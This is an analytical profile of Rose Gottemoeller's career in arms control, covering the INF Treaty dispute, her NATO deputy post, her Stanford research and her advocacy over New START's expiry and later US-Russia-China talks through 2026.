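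In 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence under President Donald Trump, explained how Russia had disguised its breach. According to his statement, ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia used an exception in the treaty that let a country test a missile of the banned range from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to base the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia tested a new cruise missile, the 9M729, from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Either series could pass as legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range. Coats did not disclose how American agencies worked out that both series used the same missile.

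Gottemoeller gave the dates at a second hearing, in December 2015 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2016). Testing began in 2008, and the first signs that the missile was ground-launched came at the end of 2011. The United States raised the matter with Moscow in 2013. In July 2014 it publicly declared Russia in violation of its obligation "not to possess, produce, or flight-test" such a missile (compliance report, quoted in Kristensen, 2014, *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*).

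Between that declaration and December 2014, Gottemoeller raised the matter with Russian officials about a dozen times, and Obama wrote to Putin. The officials told her they could not work out which missile she meant. This is hard to believe, because the Americans eventually gave them the Russian designator for the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018).

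Russia argued in turn that American armed drones broke the treaty, and that the missile defence sites planned for Romania and Poland could launch Tomahawk cruise missiles. The complaint about the sites had some basis, since their design came from a naval system. But Brian McKeon, the Pentagon official who testified beside Gottemoeller, replied that the sites lacked some of the equipment that a ship uses to fire Tomahawks.

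In late 2017 the United States published the missile's name. Russia then admitted that the missile existed but maintained that its range was legal. The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) dates this admission, which seems to be the first in public, to November 2018.

### Was the administration slow to tell Congress?

The most serious charge was that the administration had known of the breach in 2010 and kept quiet while it asked the Senate to approve New START. The timing mattered because the treaty would have failed if seven of the 71 senators who voted for it had voted no.

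Gottemoeller's defence was that nobody in the administration believed at the time Russia was breaking the INF Treaty, because the missile could have been meant for ships or aircraft. Coats's account supports her, and he served a president who had no interest in protecting Obama's record. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) also concludes that the disguised tests partly explain why the Obama administration published so little evidence.

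Her dates are less certain. At his confirmation hearing in February 2014, McKeon testified that intelligence agencies might have "flagged" a possible violation on 15 September 2010, the day before the Senate's foreign relations committee voted on New START. The full Senate voted three months later. Yet when a congressman asked Gottemoeller in 2015 whether she had had any suspicions before 2011, she answered "No, sir." If McKeon was right, someone in the government suspected a violation early enough to tell senators before they voted. His statement does not prove a cover-up, because an agency can flag a possible problem long before officials are convinced of it.

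Two other incidents hurt her credibility with Republicans. In November 2015 *The Denver Post* quoted her as saying that Russia began testing a ground-launched missile in 2008, and she had to tell a House hearing that the newspaper had got it wrong. At the same hearing, Turner asked whether she had known, while negotiating New START, about a nuclear-powered underwater weapon that Russia had just revealed. She replied with "an unequivocal no". According to a note in the published record, she had misunderstood the question and gave a detailed answer in closed session.

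The delay is clearer after 2011. At least a year passed before the United States confronted Russia, and the public finding came even later. Gottemoeller said that the agencies needed time to be sure, and that accusing a country of breaking a treaty is very serious. McKeon blamed bureaucracy for the delay in informing the Senate, joking that a letter to Congress had to get past "about 50 people", and admitted that it had taken longer than he would have liked.

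By December 2015 officials had held about 60 briefings, hearings and meetings with Congress on the subject. This shows that they informed Congress, but not that they did so promptly. Her defence is weaker on allies, because the intensive consultations she described took place in 2015, after the matter was public.

### Staying in the treaty

Gottemoeller argued that if the United States left the INF Treaty at once, it would "legalize the illegal actions" of Russia, and that allies in Europe and Asia wanted the treaty to survive. She had a precedent in the dispute over a radar that the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in the 1980s, in breach of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. President Ronald Reagan stayed in that treaty and kept pressing Moscow, which by her count took five years to return to compliance. Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian compliance and the U.S. policy response*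 makes the same argument and adds that Reagan negotiated the INF Treaty during the dispute.

She also mentioned a less encouraging example, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. After five years of failed diplomacy, the United States stopped carrying out its obligations to Russia under that treaty. One success in two cases is weak evidence that patience works. The success also came when Gorbachev wanted better relations with Washington, whereas Putin had just seized Crimea.

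McKeon listed three kinds of military response: defences against cruise missiles, ways to stop an attack before it began, and new strike weapons for American or allied forces. Some of the options would have broken the INF Treaty. The administration also considered economic sanctions over the missile, but had imposed none by the end of 2015. Mike Rogers, who chaired one of the House subcommittees, told Gottemoeller, "We are doing nothing," and wanted a deadline.

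The treaty had a commission for disputes of this kind. In 2014 Gottemoeller preferred to have presidents and ministers keep handling the matter, and in 2015 she saw no point in a commission meeting while Russia denied that the missile existed. The United States called a meeting in October 2016, the month she left for NATO. The commission met in November and made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

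*U.S. Broadens Response on INF Treaty* (Reif, 2016) reports that by December 2015 the administration had made its response to the missile part of a wider plan for dealing with Russia. The administration rotated troops through the Baltic states and central Europe, stored tanks and artillery in six eastern countries and worked on better air defences. Rogers worried that the breach would be overlooked as a result.

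His worry looks justified. Gottemoeller told the House that exposure had done Russia serious harm and that Moscow was "not free to pursue this effort unconstrained", but Russia finished its flight tests that same year and had fielded several battalions of the missile by the end of 2018. It is harder to say whether the plan met its other aim of denying Russia a significant military advantage. McKeon said that the Pentagon would make the investments whether or not Russia returned to compliance, so Russia could not have avoided them by giving up the missile.

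Gottemoeller admitted she was puzzled about why Russia wanted the 9M729, because its long-range missiles and its sea- and air-launched ones could already hit the same targets. Coats later said Russia wanted it because it was relatively cheap and hard to destroy, and could threaten Europe without using up Russia's strategic weapons.

### Further cuts, verification and Hiroshima

In Berlin in June 2013, Obama said he would seek further negotiated cuts with Russia. Gottemoeller called the effort "a difficult slog". A State Department advisory board had raised the possibility of a more informal approach. According to the Arms Control Association's *Gottemoeller Nomination Advances*, 24 Republican senators opposed this and wrote to Secretary of State John Kerry that month that any further reductions must go through a treaty, while Republicans were also suggesting that the Senate would probably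 reject one. No new agreement followed.

In speeches during these years, Gottemoeller suggested that treaty monitors might one day use public data, such as social media posts and phone sensor readings. But a government that cheats on a treaty can also plant false data or punish the people who collect it. She did not treat such data as a substitute for older methods. When Representative Loretta Sanchez asked her in 2014 how to detect violations faster, Gottemoeller said that satellites and radars under full American control mattered most.

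On 6 August 2015 Gottemoeller attended the memorial ceremony in Hiroshima on the 70th anniversary of the atomic bombing, with Caroline Kennedy, the US ambassador to Japan. Ambassadors had attended before, but Gottemoeller was the first senior official to come from Washington for it. Japan had hoped Obama would attend, and he visited the city the following May.

### What NATO's deputy can decide

In 2016 a senior State Department official called Gottemoeller to ask if she would like to be NATO's Deputy Secretary General. She told the Hoover Institution that she was astonished and asked, "why me?" She had never really worked at NATO. Obama proposed her in a letter to Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg, who also had candidates from other countries. She took office on 17 October 2016.

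The deputy secretary general holds the second most senior post in NATO's civil service but decides little alone. NATO acts by consensus among its member governments, whose ambassadors meet in the North Atlantic Council. The secretary general chairs the Council and the Nuclear Planning Group, as NATO explains, and the deputy stands in when he is away. Neither can vote or send troops. The deputy also chairs some committees, including the High-Level Task Force, according to NATO (2025). The deputy's influence comes from preparing decisions, persuading governments and making sure staff carry out what the governments have agreed.

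These limits were clearest on nuclear weapons. Gottemoeller knew the subject well, but the governments made the decisions. Extended deterrence is the US commitment to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. As part of it, the United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries whose own pilots train to deliver them, an arrangement called nuclear sharing. The bombs stay in American custody, and nobody can use them without the US president's authority. McKeon told Congress in 2015 that the allies remained strongly committed to sharing this burden, and that a modernised bomb and a new aircraft to carry it were on schedule.

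It is also difficult to tell how much Gottemoeller changed the defence of the eastern members. Allied leaders agreed at their Warsaw summit in July 2016, three months before she arrived, to station multinational battalions in Poland and the three Baltic states. The troops arrived in 2017. In its farewell notice, NATO (2019) credits her with helping to guide policy on Russia, and Stoltenberg praises her "key role" in strengthening defence and deterrence, but neither mentions a particular decision that was hers.

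According to the notice, she also managed the move to NATO's new headquarters, a very large building project, and coordinated the alliance's work against terrorism.

In May 2017 allied leaders adopted a counter-terrorism plan and agreed that NATO would join the coalition fighting Islamic State, as NATO (2017) announced. Every ally already belonged to it individually. Germany had long insisted on keeping NATO itself out, according to DW, but pressure from the Trump administration helped overcome the resistance. Days later Gottemoeller told NATO's Parliamentary Assembly in Georgia that the decision would improve coordination and that NATO would not take part in combat, as Defense News' *NATO pledges to increase efforts in anti-ISIS fight* (2017) reports. In June Stoltenberg appointed her to coordinate all of NATO's counter-terrorism work, from intelligence to training, according to NATO (2017).

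### Working with the first Trump administration

Trump became president three months after Gottemoeller arrived at NATO. Gottemoeller, the only source for this account, told the Hoover Institution that for a while there was "a bit of a threat" that he would try to pull her back. He had no real legal means of recalling her because she had resigned from the State Department to become an international civil servant, but he could have made it hard for Stoltenberg to keep her. She said she made herself useful by talking to Washington, warning colleagues of what Trump might do next and explaining to Americans what NATO was good for.

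She thought Trump had a point about defence spending. In 2014 the allies had promised to move towards spending 2 percent of their national income on defence, and she says they were not keeping the promise. American presidents had complained about low allied spending since Kennedy, but she believes Trump's threats to leave NATO, or to refuse to defend its members, "got them to wake up". The threats probably did speed up the increase in spending, but Russia's war in Ukraine was also a reason to spend more, and it is hard to separate the two effects. In the interview she does not weigh the risk that such threats weaken extended deterrence, which works only if Moscow believes that the United States would fight for its allies.

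Gottemoeller dealt with the INF Treaty again in this post. In October 2018 Trump decided to withdraw, and Coats travelled to Brussels to brief NATO officials on the Russian missile, according to Shephard Media's *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty*. That December NATO's foreign ministers jointly declared Russia in violation. The United States gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Gottemoeller had warned in 2014 that leaving would free Russia from its obligations. By 2019 that argument was much weaker because Russia had already deployed the missiles.

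On 17 July 2019, NATO announced that Mircea Geoană of Romania would succeed Gottemoeller. SeeNews' *NATO appoints Romanian ex-foreign minister Mircea Geoana as deputy secretary general* reported that he would start in mid-October. NATO's ambassadors said farewell to her on 16 October, and Geoană took over the next day. Some sources mistakenly date the end of her time at NATO to July, probably because of the announcement.

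## Research and policy advice at Stanford since 2019

After leaving NATO, Gottemoeller moved to Stanford with help from former secretary of state George Shultz and from Michael McFaul, a colleague in the Obama administration. She works at the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation and is a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank on the same campus. Her title at the center was Steven C. Házy Lecturer in 2022 and William J. Perry Lecturer in 2025, and Stanford now describes her as a senior research scholar.

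She created a graduate course, Verification of 21st Century Arms Control Treaties, on the technical means of checking compliance with nuclear, chemical and biological agreements. She also teaches a course on contemporary international security.

Gottemoeller told Stanford University that she is very active in unofficial "Track 2" talks. She belongs to a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences that meets retired officials, scientists and academics from Russia, China and India and passes on any good ideas to the US government. American and Russian experts kept meeting after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The aim with China is more basic, because Beijing has long refused official nuclear talks with Washington. She told the Freeman Spogli Institute that unofficial meetings could help create the conditions for China to eventually agree to official ones.

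### What the next treaty should limit

In a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, Gottemoeller said she hoped a successor to New START would directly limit warheads, including non-strategic ones, as well as three new Russian weapons that New START did not cover. Verifying the warhead limits would be difficult because inspectors would have to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it is built. Nobody had tried this under a treaty, so she wanted work to start at once to have a treaty ready by 2026.

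By 2022 she was advising the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that looks after American warheads, on ways to monitor them. Frank Rose, her successor as assistant secretary of state, was one of the agency's leaders. Gottemoeller thought the United States was "well prepared for a new negotiation", but no negotiation followed.

In 2021, Gottemoeller argued for nuclear limits partly because an arms race would use up national wealth just when the United States needed to stay ahead in artificial intelligence, cyber technology, quantum computing and sensors. She added that the country would have to be "very careful, judicious, and straightforward" about using such technologies in military systems. These remarks did not address international limits on AI.

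In August 2022 she developed the argument in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Russia Matters summarised in *The Case Against a New Arms Race*. She wrote that better sensors may soon let a country track its enemy's nuclear missiles, making them easier to destroy, and that swarms of small automated drones would increasingly decide wars. She concluded that Washington should modernise its nuclear forces as planned but focus mainly on the new technologies.

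The prediction about sensors could support the opposite policy, because a government that fears for its missiles may want more of them or may plan to fire them sooner. The argument about money is also stronger against building new weapons than against uploading, which means putting stored warheads onto missiles or bombers already in service. Uploading became the main subject of dispute over the next three years.

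### Two nuclear rivals

In 2022 and 2023 Gottemoeller served on the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan group that Congress set up to review American strategy. She and the other members approved its final report in 2023. They concluded that between 2027 and 2035 the United States would, for the first time, face two nuclear rivals of comparable strength. Planners had treated China as a "lesser included case", assuming that forces large enough to deter Russia would also deter China. The commissioners thought this approach would no longer work, and that the United States needed nuclear forces "either larger in size, different in composition, or both".

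They also reviewed the existing plan to replace American land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. They called it necessary but not sufficient, and wanted the Pentagon to finish it without adding requirements that might delay the new submarine and land-based missile.

This was a change of emphasis for Gottemoeller. In 2021 she had said that China's numbers were still small and that a build-up would take long enough to give the United States plenty of warning. She still believed there was time, but she now accepted that the United States might need a larger force. The phrase "or both" also left much undecided. Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy in 2020, served on the same commission. Two years later he and Gottemoeller disagreed about what to do with New START.

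### The case she made to the Senate

By then the treaty was only partly working. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, which also ended notifications and data exchanges. The Biden administration declared this a violation. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the treaty's limits for one year after it expired on 5 February 2026. Trump told reporters this sounded like "a good idea", but his government did not formally reply.

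On 10 December 2025 Gottemoeller and Billingslea testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. In her written statement, *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on an “Arms Race 2.0”* (2025), she put modernisation first. Like the commission, she wanted the existing programme finished on time and without additions. She expected the threat from China to arrive only in the mid-2030s, when the programme would be nearly complete and money would be available for new needs.

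She also said the United States should prepare to upload warheads but not do it yet. She cited a 2022 Pentagon estimate that China might have 1,500 warheads by 2035. If China deployed them all, it would have none in reserve. The United States has about 3,700 warheads, and New START allowed it to deploy 1,550, which leaves roughly 2,000 in reserve. Even if China somehow built another 1,000, its total of 2,500 would be about two-thirds of the American stockpile.

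The comparison is reassuring about China, but it does not show how many weapons the United States needs, because the commission was concerned about China and Russia together. Russia's 1,550 deployed warheads and China's possible 1,500 add up to 3,050, which is much closer to the whole American stockpile. Deterrence does not require the United States to match that total, since it depends on how many American weapons would survive an attack and what they could hit.

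Her third proposal was to accept Putin's offer. The commission had found that Russia had active warhead and missile production lines, and that its newer missiles could carry many more warheads. Without limits, Russia could add warheads quickly while the Pentagon was still planning for China. She argued that keeping the limits for a year would prevent this without stopping American preparations. She also called it "an easy win" for Trump, who wanted to be seen as a peacemaker.

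Gottemoeller's one proposed improvement to the offer was for both countries to resume inspections, notifications and data exchanges until the treaty expired. Washington would then have up-to-date information on Russian forces at the start of the year without a treaty. But she proposed this eight weeks before the deadline, so even if Moscow had agreed at once, there would have been little time for inspections.

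She suggested smaller steps for China. Beijing could promise not to undermine New START's limits and agree to ban weapons that travel partway around the Earth in orbit before hitting a target. She also proposed a centre for exchanging routine messages about nuclear risks, like the one Washington has with Moscow, citing her April 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay "Arms Control Is Not Dead Yet".

She gave three reasons why Xi Jinping might agree. He had accepted summit meetings with Trump, a Chinese policy paper had just mentioned nuclear "transparency" favourably for the first time, and Chinese experts at Track 2 talks had begun to explain why their country was modernising its forces. All three were signs that China was willing to talk, but accepting limits would be a much bigger step.

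Gottemoeller also asked the administration to repeat, at the highest level, its promise to defend allies with nuclear weapons. Otherwise some allies might be tempted to build their own, which she thought would increase the danger and take money from conventional defence. In April 2026 she told the Hoover Institution that Europeans did not trust the United States and would not fully trust it even under a new president. If she is right, repeating the promise may not be enough.

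### Critics who wanted the limits to end

Billingslea agreed with Gottemoeller about modernisation but saw the treaty as an obstacle. His *Arms Race 2.0* argues that New START's framework may hinder the American response to China and Russia, according to the summary on the website of his think tank, the Hudson Institute. He told the senators that his 2020 warning about China now seemed "overly optimistic". The Washington Times (2025), reporting on his testimony, puts China's deployed force at more than 600 warheads and describes it as ahead of schedule.

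He has a point about the limits, because under them the Pentagon could plan and prepare to upload warheads but could not deploy more than 1,550. How much this matters depends on how much China's arsenal would grow in one more year. To go from 600 warheads to 1,500 by 2035, China would have to add about 90 a year. One year of growth at that rate seems a modest drawback if the alternative is a rapid Russian build-up. The drawback would be greater if China were building much faster, or if the one-year extension turned into several.

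Verification was a more serious problem for Gottemoeller's plan. She told the senators that Russia had not started a build-up beyond the limits. But in a footnote she cited a State Department finding that Russia had probably been close to the limit on deployed warheads for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it for part of the year. After 5 February, neither country would have the right to inspect. The legal ban on interfering with the other's satellites would also lapse, which she admitted worried her.

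On 3 February 2026, two days before the treaty expired, Gottemoeller and two other former officials testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on whether to extend the limits. In her written testimony, she again supported one more year. The headline in Salem's *Morning Briefing* (2026) was that the witnesses opposed an extension, which cannot be true of all three.

Mark Schneider thought Trump was right not to extend the treaty. In *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, Schneider (2026) called it the worst arms control treaty since the Reagan administration and complained that it contained only three limits. He quoted the Russian arms control expert Aleksey Arbatov, who had described it as essentially a treaty to limit American forces. That criticism was reasonable if Russia was going to shrink its forces anyway, as some of the treaty's opponents argued in 2010, but it is hard to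 reconcile with the commission's finding that Russia is now able to expand them.

### After the treaty

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to keep its limits. In a post reproduced in The Cipher Brief's *After New START America Weighs a New Nuclear Strategy*, Trump called the treaty badly negotiated, said it was being "grossly violated", and asked American experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

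Gottemoeller repeated her warning that day in the *Statement on the Expiration of New START* (2026) from FP4A, an advocacy group she advises. She said it was against American interests to face China's build-up and a rapid Russian upload of warheads at the same time. Around then, she joked about Trump's criticism of her treaty at a Stanford meeting, according to the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026).

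Jeffrey Lewis, one of the podcast's hosts, likes to call this the first time since the early 1970s that Washington and Moscow have had no treaty limiting their arms. He says Gottemoeller objects that there was another long gap after the first SALT agreement expired, because its successor was never ratified. Lewis replies that the 1972 treaty on missile defences was still in force. Both are right on their own terms, because the earlier gap was only in limits on offensive weapons.

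Lewis and Stein also discussed a press report that Trump's envoys Jared Kushner and Steve Witkoff had made a handshake deal with the Russians to stay within the limits for six months while talks began. Lewis pointed out that without verification or agreed definitions, each country could do more or less what it liked. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that US officials later denied any such deal existed. He wrote in late September that there was no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers.

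There was no visible sign of the rapid Russian upload of warheads that Gottemoeller feared. But satellites cannot count the warheads on a missile, so an upload could have gone undetected. Only inspectors could count them, and they have not visited Russian bases under the treaty since early 2020.

Gottemoeller has also worked on monitoring a place that inspectors cannot freely enter. A paper published in August 2026, which Stanford lists among her publications, applies satellite images and other public information to safety at Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that Russian forces have occupied since 2022. As under secretary, she had suggested using public data to help monitor treaties. Her other recent publications include a June 2026 article, "The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence and the Coming Crisis in Strategic Stability".

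### No talks yet

Official statements from both countries show interest in a new agreement but no formal negotiation. The main dispute is over who should take part. The Trump administration wants China included. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said at the Hudson Institute that China claims to want to avoid an arms race but provides almost no information that would let others check this claim. China has repeatedly refused to join, saying its arsenal is much smaller. Russia says that if China takes part, Britain and France should too.

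In June 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Moscow had noticed American signals about possible two-way talks, but that Washington would first have to change its policy towards Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, 2026). In late September Trump called for three-way talks during Xi's state visit to the United States, according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). The Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, responded on 28 September that talks with Washington should have begun "yesterday", Reuters reported.

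In October Peskov said the Americans wanted to discuss nuclear disarmament at a possible meeting of Trump, Putin and Xi, but that China was not ready for talks in that format (RT, 2026). On 17 November he told reporters that Russia and the United States should urgently discuss arms control between themselves first (RIA Novosti, 2026).

Three days later Ryabkov was more cautious. He said a meeting of the three leaders in China might be a starting point, but he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, with or without China (RIA Novosti, 2026). The two Russian statements are compatible, because Peskov was describing what Moscow says it wants and Ryabkov was describing what he expected to happen.

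Trump's interest has therefore not yet led to the nuclear deals Gottemoeller hoped for at summits in 2026. In the April podcast, she praised his fast deal-making for securing a ceasefire and the return of hostages in Gaza, but said he neglected the slow technical work that makes a deal last. Arms control agreements need a great deal of that work.

### Clinton, NATO and what went wrong with Russia

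*Security Through Cooperation*, published in April 2026, is Gottemoeller's history of American policy towards Russia after the Cold War. She calls it "the other side of the NATO enlargement story".

Gottemoeller disputes the Kremlin's claim that Clinton set out to threaten Russia by pointing to the order of events. Clinton first sought a lasting security, economic and political relationship with Moscow, she told the Hoover Institution, and former presidents Nixon and George H. W. Bush encouraged him. Lech Wałęsa of Poland and Václav Havel of the Czech Republic persuaded him to enlarge NATO only later, during 1993 and 1994, and he then pursued both goals. Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, handled much of the cooperation. Chernomyrdin, a former gas executive, knew whom to call in Moscow to resolve problems.

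Gottemoeller is a good witness to what Clinton intended in those first two years, since she took notes on his calls to Yeltsin. But she left the White House in December 1994, more than four years before Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO. One can also criticise enlargement without believing that Clinton wanted to threaten Russia. Yeltsin's outburst about a "cold peace" came while the two presidents were still on good terms, which suggests that the policy was already damaging the relationship, whatever Clinton's motives.

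In the book, Gottemoeller also asks why Putin, who offered help after the attacks of 11 September 2001, later turned against the United States. She gives little weight to the American withdrawal from the missile defence treaty and more to his fear of rivals at home, which she sees in the 2003 arrest of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, Russia's richest man, who was starting to use his money in politics. She also points to Ukraine's Orange Revolution, when mass protests defeated the Kremlin's preferred candidate for president. In her view, this was when Putin first realised that Ukraine might choose its own direction.

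She adds that the crisis before Russia seized Crimea was about Ukraine's agreement with the European Union, not NATO. That is true of the immediate cause, but in the podcast she does not mention NATO's promise in 2008, between the Orange Revolution and the seizure of Crimea, that Ukraine would one day become a member. Leaving it out makes it easier to treat NATO as a later excuse.

Gottemoeller told Stanford University that the policy of cooperation "worked for a time, but ultimately failed". She thinks that some business ties, perhaps in oil and gas, could resume after the war in Ukraine, but that deep cooperation will have to wait for a new leader in the Kremlin. She does not apply this condition to nuclear limits. Four months before the book came out, she urged Trump to agree on them with Putin.
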